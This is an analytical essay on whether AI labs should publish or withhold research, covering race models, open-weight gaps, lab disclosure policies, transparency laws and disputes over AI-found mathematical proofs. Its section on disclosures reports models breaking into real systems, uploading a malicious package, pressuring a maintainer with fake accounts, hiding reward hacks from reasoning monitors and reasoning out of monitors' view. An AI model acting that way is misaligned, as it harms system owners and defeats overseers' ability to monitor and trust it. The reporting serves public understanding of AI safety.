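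By Arrow's reasoning, labs might do less research if a rule or strong norm made them all publish. When a single lab chooses to publish, its rivals can build on its work and still profit from their own secrets. Bostrom thought such a choice would probably speed up progress, especially if the research concerned theory or better production methods, though he mentioned one economic model in which free research discourages so much commercial research that growth slows. Publishing R1 was one lab's choice, and the research concerned a better production method. Spending on AI has risen steeply since then, so the publication evidently did not put investors off, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a general rule.

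Bostrom judged that almost any increase in openness would be beneficial in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost and faster progress would bring economic gains. He expected the effect to be modest because so much AI research was already public in 2017. The same increase would matter more in 2026, now that labs keep more of their research private.

Bostrom worried most about the period just before AI far exceeds human ability. If every developer has the same algorithms, they can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader, like Alexander's careful developer, could then run out of time for safety work. Bostrom imagined a lab that needs six months to build and test controls once its system exists. He also considered a leader that can make its system safe only by making it much slower, for example a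 hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A lab with a long lead could accept that handicap for a while, but a lab with a close rival might not be able to.

Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control the most powerful systems and shape the future to suit itself. Musk used this argument for giving as many people as possible access to AI. Bostrom took this benefit seriously but saw limits to it. If everyone has the algorithms, power goes to whoever owns the most computers, which favours existing governments and large companies. He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because they might share the same flaw if their makers had copied the same published design.

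Bostrom considered a compromise in which a lab publishes its early research and stops when the technology becomes dangerous. Most early findings would have spread by then, so publishing them does little to make the final race closer. But a lab that is free to stop has not really committed to sharing, so its early openness does little to prevent a later monopoly. Sutskever had proposed much the same policy in his 2016 email, and OpenAI's later history supports Bostrom's objection.

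He favoured openness, with few qualifications, about safety techniques and about a lab's goals and governance. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety research because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, which tests show fairly quickly.

### A race between two teams

Bostrom's concern about a close race draws on a model he developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

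Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams and e = 0.5, each team values the other's safe victory at half its own, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team can win by going just below 0.3. Winning this way has an expected value of almost 0.3 for the second team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team will cut its safety and win.

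The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2. The second team would then have to cut its safety below 0.1 to win, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets from losing. In general, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by e, capped at 1.

| Leader's advantage | Its safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
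| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also concluded that teams take greater risks when they know their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose neither team knows either capability, only that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Each team then does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams learn both capabilities, the average lead is about 0.17, the leader's average safety level is about 0.33, and the average risk rises to 67%.

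This result is about knowing a rival's capability, so it applies more directly to published test scores and figures like the ones Pachocki released than to method papers. But the teams in the model cannot agree on a limit, and such an agreement was Pachocki's reason for publishing his figures.

The model applies to methods only if we assume that a paper helps the trailing team more than the leader. A paper that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 would then raise the risk from 20% to 80%. The assumption is plausible when the leader publishes, but DeepSeek was the follower, and its American rivals had more computing power to exploit the same ideas. Its paper could have left the gap unchanged or even widened it.

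### How close the race was in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the gap between models with public weights and the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

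The gap differs somewhat on other measures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had only reached the level of closed models from the spring. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the smaller gap may understate how far behind open models are.

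If these figures are roughly right, a leading lab that paused a system for Bostrom's six months could expect an open model to match it before the six months ended, at least in general ability. The lab may have more time, because the estimates compare only models the public can use and, as Raschka pointed out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

However, a leading lab's nearest rivals are other labs that also keep their methods secret. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February. None of the three labs publishes how it trains its best models, but withholding methods has not given them the room to pause that Bostrom hoped a lead would provide.

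### What can be blamed on publication

The effect of publishing methods is hard to isolate because labs can learn from their rivals in other ways. Bostrom named one in 2017, the movement of staff between labs. A lab can also study a rival's published results, as DeepSeek could after OpenAI announced o1. Raschka calculates that R1 was 130 days behind at its release, which is exactly the time between the announcements of o1 and R1. But DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1, so it was already working in this direction. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, with a report describing a similar approach. If DeepSeek had published nothing, rivals could still have learned much of the same from Moonshot that day.

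A lab can distill a rival's model using only that model's answers, without a published paper. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to @IT. A lab can also train on a rival model's answers unintentionally. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies deliberately adding such material in the last phase of that training.

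The history of the gap is also inconclusive, because measures of it disagree. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes a similar pattern in a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In that report, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 and by 3.3 points in mid-2026. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months just before R1's release and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months.

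The first two estimates are consistent with closed labs having read DeepSeek's paper and used its ideas with more computing power, while the third is consistent with the paper having helped other open developers catch up. Computing budgets and data were changing at the same time, so neither explanation can be ruled out. The estimates also track released weights, so they would miss a closed lab that had quietly benefited from a published method.

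R1 offers some evidence that a closer race makes labs hurry. A week after its release, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to assess the risks of new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. This is what the race model predicts. But DeepSeek had released a method, the weights and a free app together, and OpenAI had several other competitors. The app's sudden popularity probably worried OpenAI more than the published method did.

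A fairer test would compare discoveries that labs published with similar ones they withheld, and measure how soon rivals matched each. That requires knowing when rivals adopted a secret method, which only the labs could reveal. On the available evidence, publishing a method can save rivals weeks or months of work on it, but nobody has shown that publishing is much of the reason the overall race is close.

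### China's draft export controls

China's government may soon have more control over what its labs share. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies need a licence to export or may not export at all. The commerce ministry said the AI controls were meant to keep the technology safe and controllable, and mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

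The draft covers methods as well as finished models. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a company would need a licence to export a frontier model's weights, source code or design, or the techniques used to improve its training. A model would qualify if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or ranked among the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. R1 has 671 billion parameters, well below the size threshold, but its ranking in early 2025 might have qualified it. The draft would ban the export of some technologies outright, including AI that can write highly effective malicious code. The Straits Times describes a narrower licensing rule, limited to models trained on data that the state considers important.

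Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt. Licensing could not undo the publication of the R1 paper, since researchers around the world have already copied and improved its method. The government also promises simpler procedures for new open-source exports, including automatic licences.

The exemption is less clear for a method that a lab has not yet published. If posting a paper counts as an export, the lab would need permission before publishing its best ideas. If it doesn't, a lab could exempt a method from the controls by publishing it first. Colville considers it an open question whether automatic licensing will only add paperwork or give the state new power over open-source AI.

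Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries consider the draft. Comments were due by 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled which technologies the controls would cover and which activities companies had to register.

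## Anthropic: publishing safety research and withholding capability research

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, publishes what it counts as safety research but generally withholds work that makes models more capable. It tries not to publish the kind of work that DeepSeek's paper on R1 described.

It set out this policy in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), six days before OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4. The essay describes three kinds of research:

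- **Capabilities** research makes models better at any sort of task. It includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms, so DeepSeek's GRPO would count.
- **Alignment capabilities** research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Alignment science** tests whether those methods work and where they fail. It includes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned.

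Anthropic generally doesn't publish capability research because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". OpenAI's main reason for secrecy that month was competition. Anthropic was also careful about demonstrating what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and released it only once public models had nearly caught up.

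That restraint did not last, and by October 2026 a Claude model shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now gives a further reason for secrecy. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes rules for AI legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief proposes limits on training models"), he wants to protect model weights and confidential information about algorithms, and to tighten controls on chip exports. He argues that tighter export controls would help the United States keep its lead over China and so give American companies room to be careful. Scott Alexander made a similar argument in 2015 about labs rather than countries.

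### MIRI's stricter policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had gone much further in 2018 by making its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains why a group with nothing to sell would withhold its research.

MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, and could not tell in advance whether a new idea would help only with safety. Some ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This guards against hidden errors but does not make computers faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery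 of machine learning. MIRI favoured long delays before publishing because it might take five or ten years to find out which kind of idea it had.

MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought because they feared where these might lead. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. MIRI doubted that outsiders would get much from its half-finished ideas. It compared them to Faraday's notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

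MIRI expected secrecy to make it substantially harder to recruit, raise money, get outside criticism and work with others on the same problems. Two years later it reported that the new research had largely failed to meet its hopes, and in 2024 it turned towards policy and outreach. Ambitious research often fails, so this is not much evidence against secrecy. But MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy protected the world from anything, or whether critics would have spotted the research's problems sooner.

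### Why safety knowledge should spread first

Anthropic wants to "differentially accelerate" safety work, that is, speed it up relative to everything else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model shows why this could help. In that model, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, and the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

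Suppose someone publishes a technique that makes safety cheaper, so that each unit costs only c units of speed. The second team then gains less by cutting corners, and the leader's highest affordable safety level becomes

s = lead / (c × e)

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity, e, of 0.5, publishing different kinds of work has very different effects.

| What becomes public | Lead | Cost of safety (c) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
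|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A technique that halves the cost of safety | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A method that halves the lead | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Work that does both | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The second row describes what Anthropic hopes will happen, and the third describes why it withholds capability research. The last row describes work that helps safety and rivals equally, so publishing it has no net benefit.

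This assumes that other labs adopt the technique. Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, asks why they would take notice of published safety work, and complains that the essay never discusses incentives, though founders, funders and staff all have strong incentives to go faster. A lab will readily adopt a safety technique that also improves its product, but it has less reason to adopt one that only slows it down, because much of the benefit goes to everyone else. So the safety research most likely to spread may be the research that most improves capabilities.

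### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, published an influential version in 2017. They used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. For each judgment, a person chose which of two short clips looked more like a backflip, so nobody had to write a formula for a good one.

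For a language model, the method has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to a request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write answers that score highly.

The reward model usually learns by treating the difference between two scores as a prediction of the person's choice:

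P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. After each choice, training adjusts the scores to make the prediction more accurate.

RLHF was safety research in the sense that it gave people a way to teach behaviour they could recognise but not define. It was also very useful commercially. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The introduction to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) calls RLHF a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. ChatGPT's success pushed Google to release products faster.

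Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety disagree about whether RLHF "really" was safety research, but maintained that it was. It argued that its later safety methods would have been impossible without RLHF, and that more honest models can help with alignment research. It also thought developers might invest more in safety work if that work made models more valuable.

These are better reasons for doing the research than for publishing it, since they leave out how much faster everyone else moved as a result. The safety benefit also looks smaller than people once hoped, given Christiano's 2026 warning that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. A defender can plausibly reply that OpenAI had the method anyway and would probably have built ChatGPT even if nobody had published it, but this reply seems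 weaker for the many competitors that followed.

Anthropic's choices in 2022 show how hard it is to separate safety research from capability research. That spring it kept Claude private to avoid speeding up the field, yet in April it published a detailed paper on training assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), along with a dataset of human comparisons of model responses. A rival could learn far more from the paper than from a public chatbot. In the paper's experiments, RLHF improved larger models' scores on some standard tests.

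Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, is a similar case. Anthropic classes it as alignment research, but the same essay also cites it as an early example of AI speeding up AI development, because it reduces the need for human feedback.

Even interpretability research can help people build better models. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Later that year a team led by Stanford researchers used a test based on induction heads to find what rivals to the transformer lacked, then designed a new architecture, H3, to supply it. H3 did not displace the transformer, so it did little harm, but MIRI feared this kind of unplanned use.

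Labs could withhold any research that serves both safety and capability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On closed door AI safety research* suspects that they already do this with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that are hard for people to judge. Scalable oversight is useful for capability, so labs would probably not publish it by default. But the commenter estimates that it also makes up a large share of their safety research, so keeping it secret would leave much less to share.

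### The lab as judge

Anthropic decides for itself whether a piece of research counts as safety or capabilities, and its policy gives no outsider the power to overrule it. It had no product to protect in 2022, but in 2026 it sells some of the most capable models in the world, so withholding a method as "capabilities" research protects its revenue as well as the public. As with GPT-4, outsiders can't separate the commercial motive from the safety motive by looking at what is left unpublished.

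The same problem affects Anthropic's judgments of risk. According to its *Risk Report*, the company publishes a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the policy, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

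Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. The public knows about this weakness because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was free to describe it.

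Staff provide another check on what Anthropic tells the public. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists its plans for reducing risk, has a redacted public version and a full one that goes to every full-time employee, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to mislead the public without many of its own people noticing. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noticed that the public version contained no goal for alignment.

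Outside assessors provide a further check. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company. Sam Altman responded with the same pledge for OpenAI, which signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect what it can conclude. This arrangement is an improvement on a lab checking its own work, although thezvi points out that it gives less access than Altman promised.

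### Missing and flattering results

A lab can mislead without publishing anything false. Suppose it tries 20 useless safety techniques on a test that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the lab writes up only the successes, readers will probably see a technique that seems to work and none of the failures.

Google (2025) reported publishing more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, but a company can define those subjects as it likes, and a count of papers doesn't show what it chose not to publish.

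Most of what outsiders know about the research labs withhold comes from staff. DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that a comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 had been blocked. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. After he left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

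The account relies on people who had left or spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did publish economic research that year. But Kwon's argument would be worrying if labs applied it to safety research. A lab can always work on a solution, and if it waits for one before describing the problem, other labs will keep making the same mistake.

Labs can also be selective within the reports they publish. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi accuses Google of switching which predecessor it compares its new model with, so that the new one always wins. Sometimes labs release a model without a report. Fortune found in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its version of a system card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations.

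### Disclosures that hurt

Labs have also published findings that make them look bad. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four real attacks by Anthropic's models. The models broke into real systems, which they mistook for simulated targets in a test, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

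In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented accounts to pressure the person who ran it. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

These reports surely did Anthropic some harm, but they are imperfect evidence of candour because the victims might have discovered the break-ins themselves, and the institute published its own account. Anthropic's first explanation was also more favourable to its models. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint about a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

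A disclosure is stronger evidence of a lab's honesty when nobody else could have made it, as with Google's account of a training error. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which Google meant to penalise a model for reward hacking (gaming its reward), but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, which Google's monitors read to catch misbehaviour.

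Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

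This is a useful warning, and other labs can easily act on it by not applying such penalties to the reasoning. It hardly helps anyone build a stronger model. Google could admit the result fairly comfortably because it came from a small run that was not part of any product and supported a policy Google already had. Publishing the same result about Gemini would have been harder.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a less comfortable statement on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Claude's character is part of what Anthropic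 sells, and no outsider could have forced the company to comment on its training in general. Although this is no reason to think the statement false, it does help the team's case, because an unreliable training method is a reason to invest in looking inside models.

Safety reports can also reveal competitive information. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic's August 2026 report described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Rivals learned that Anthropic had a better unreleased model, but not how it had built it. In April, Anthropic had similarly published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at hacking, according to *The Deferral Trap*, an essay from the University of Maryland.

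Google now divides its disclosures in much the same way. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long and names only the usual kinds of data and training methods, while the safety report is 217 pages long. Anthropic's policy has become common practice among the leading labs, though they may not share its reasons.

Frank safety reports do not guarantee careful decisions. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, helped inform the public about the risks of each major model, and OpenAI still released the models. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

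### What the law requires

Until recently, labs had no legal duty to publish safety information, though some had promised to. California changed this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

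| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | safety framework, report with each new frontier model | similar to California's | summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| Sent to officials | serious incidents within 15 days, regular summaries of risks from internal use | serious incidents within 72 hours | full safety framework and model reports, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
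| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Google released a frontier model without a safety report today, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would risk a fine in California. The fine would be small for Alphabet, which took in $1 million about every 80 seconds in the third quarter of 2025. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more, because it also covers voluntary statements.

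None of these laws requires a lab to publish its training methods or safety research, and California lets companies redact trade secrets. SB 53 defines serious incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably did not cover most of the break-ins Anthropic reported. The law did not require Google to disclose its training error, or Lindsey to say that alignment training generalises poorly.

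Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei counts that among the choices that had some downside for the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that transparency laws were not enough but had felt like all that was possible. Yet according to thezvi, a draft Anthropic bill that leaked later that year would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for federal rules that states could make stricter. He also proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators could see experiments that a lab had left out of its reports, and could tell others about them if the lab had no power to prevent it.

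## Mathematics in 2026: AI-found proofs released in bulk or held back

Outsiders can rarely repeat a frontier lab's experiments, but they can check a mathematical proof on their own computers if it is written in a form that software can read. Mathematics should therefore be an easy field to publish openly in. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved several of its most famous open problems and released the proofs in four different ways. By the second release, thousands of mathematicians had signed a protest.

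The right form for an AI-found proof is usually Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the author. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people must still check that the statement in the code means the same as the one mathematicians wanted to prove. If the lab also publishes an ordinary paper, someone has to check the paper too, because its argument may differ from the Lean proof.

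For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A paper might prove this by cutting a square into L-shaped strips. The Lean version might instead go from each n to the next, using n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². If the computer accepts the Lean version, the fact is certain, but nobody has checked the argument about strips.

### Navier–Stokes: a press call, a paper and a Lean proof

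The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. It accepts four possible answers. A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D are that a flow can break down even if the outside force is smooth.

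OpenAI said on a press call on 8 September 2026 that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Outsiders could not yet read the proof. OpenAI then posted a paper and a Lean proof of statements C and D from the official problem description. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a flow driven by an outside force should count, but the official description allows such a force.

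*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) discloses a fair amount about OpenAI's method. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and gave different versions of the question to separate groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. Nearly 100 agents first settled an easier question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

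The agents used about 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion on the whole effort. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Few universities could afford to repeat that. OpenAI did not name the model, and it described the prompts without quoting them.

On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is secure either way, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the proof will read the paper, whose argument Lean has not checked.

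### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published three related results about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. One showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. The two Spanish mathematicians had combined infinitely many well-behaved layers to build flows that break down. But these flows needed a rough outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have overcome this difficulty.

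Buckmaster said that OpenAI had started working on the problem after hearing of his progress, and that it had followed the unusual approach he and Alpöge had spent months developing. He also asked whether their drafts, which they had put into OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had contributed to the solution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

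OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It accepts that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and said it had offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved its own Euler problem by totally different means, but the magazine reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

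OpenAI says a rumour prompted its effort, which supports part of Buckmaster's complaint. The rumour alone was useful to OpenAI, much as OpenAI's announcement of o1 had been useful to its rivals. Outsiders can't tell from the proof whether OpenAI gained anything more. They would have to examine the company's training data and internal messages.

The race also made the published work worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but released them early after OpenAI heard about their work. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". Researchers who fear that a lab will beat them to a result may also stop discussing unfinished work or putting it into the lab's tools. OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and lets people with personal accounts opt out, but customers can't verify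 this themselves.

Mathematicians had complained about credit before. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, which it had not yet released, with a statement on its "responsibility to the mathematical community" (Monash Lens, *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*). OpenAI said in its press release that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported.

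### What mathematicians asked for

A working group of mathematicians and other scholars had anticipated many of these problems in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The group wanted researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work, and reserve authorship for people. It objected to labs announcing results by press release, often with no paper, because this publicizes results before experts can evaluate them. It also held that nobody should, in principle, need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof.

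On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published the letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their main argument, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem was useful partly because people had to invent new ideas to solve it and taught those ideas to others. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the medallists' complaint that labs rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September.

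OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged that labs could ignore the group or use its advice for publicity, but said he joined because mathematicians could hardly complain about how labs behaved if they refused to suggest anything better.

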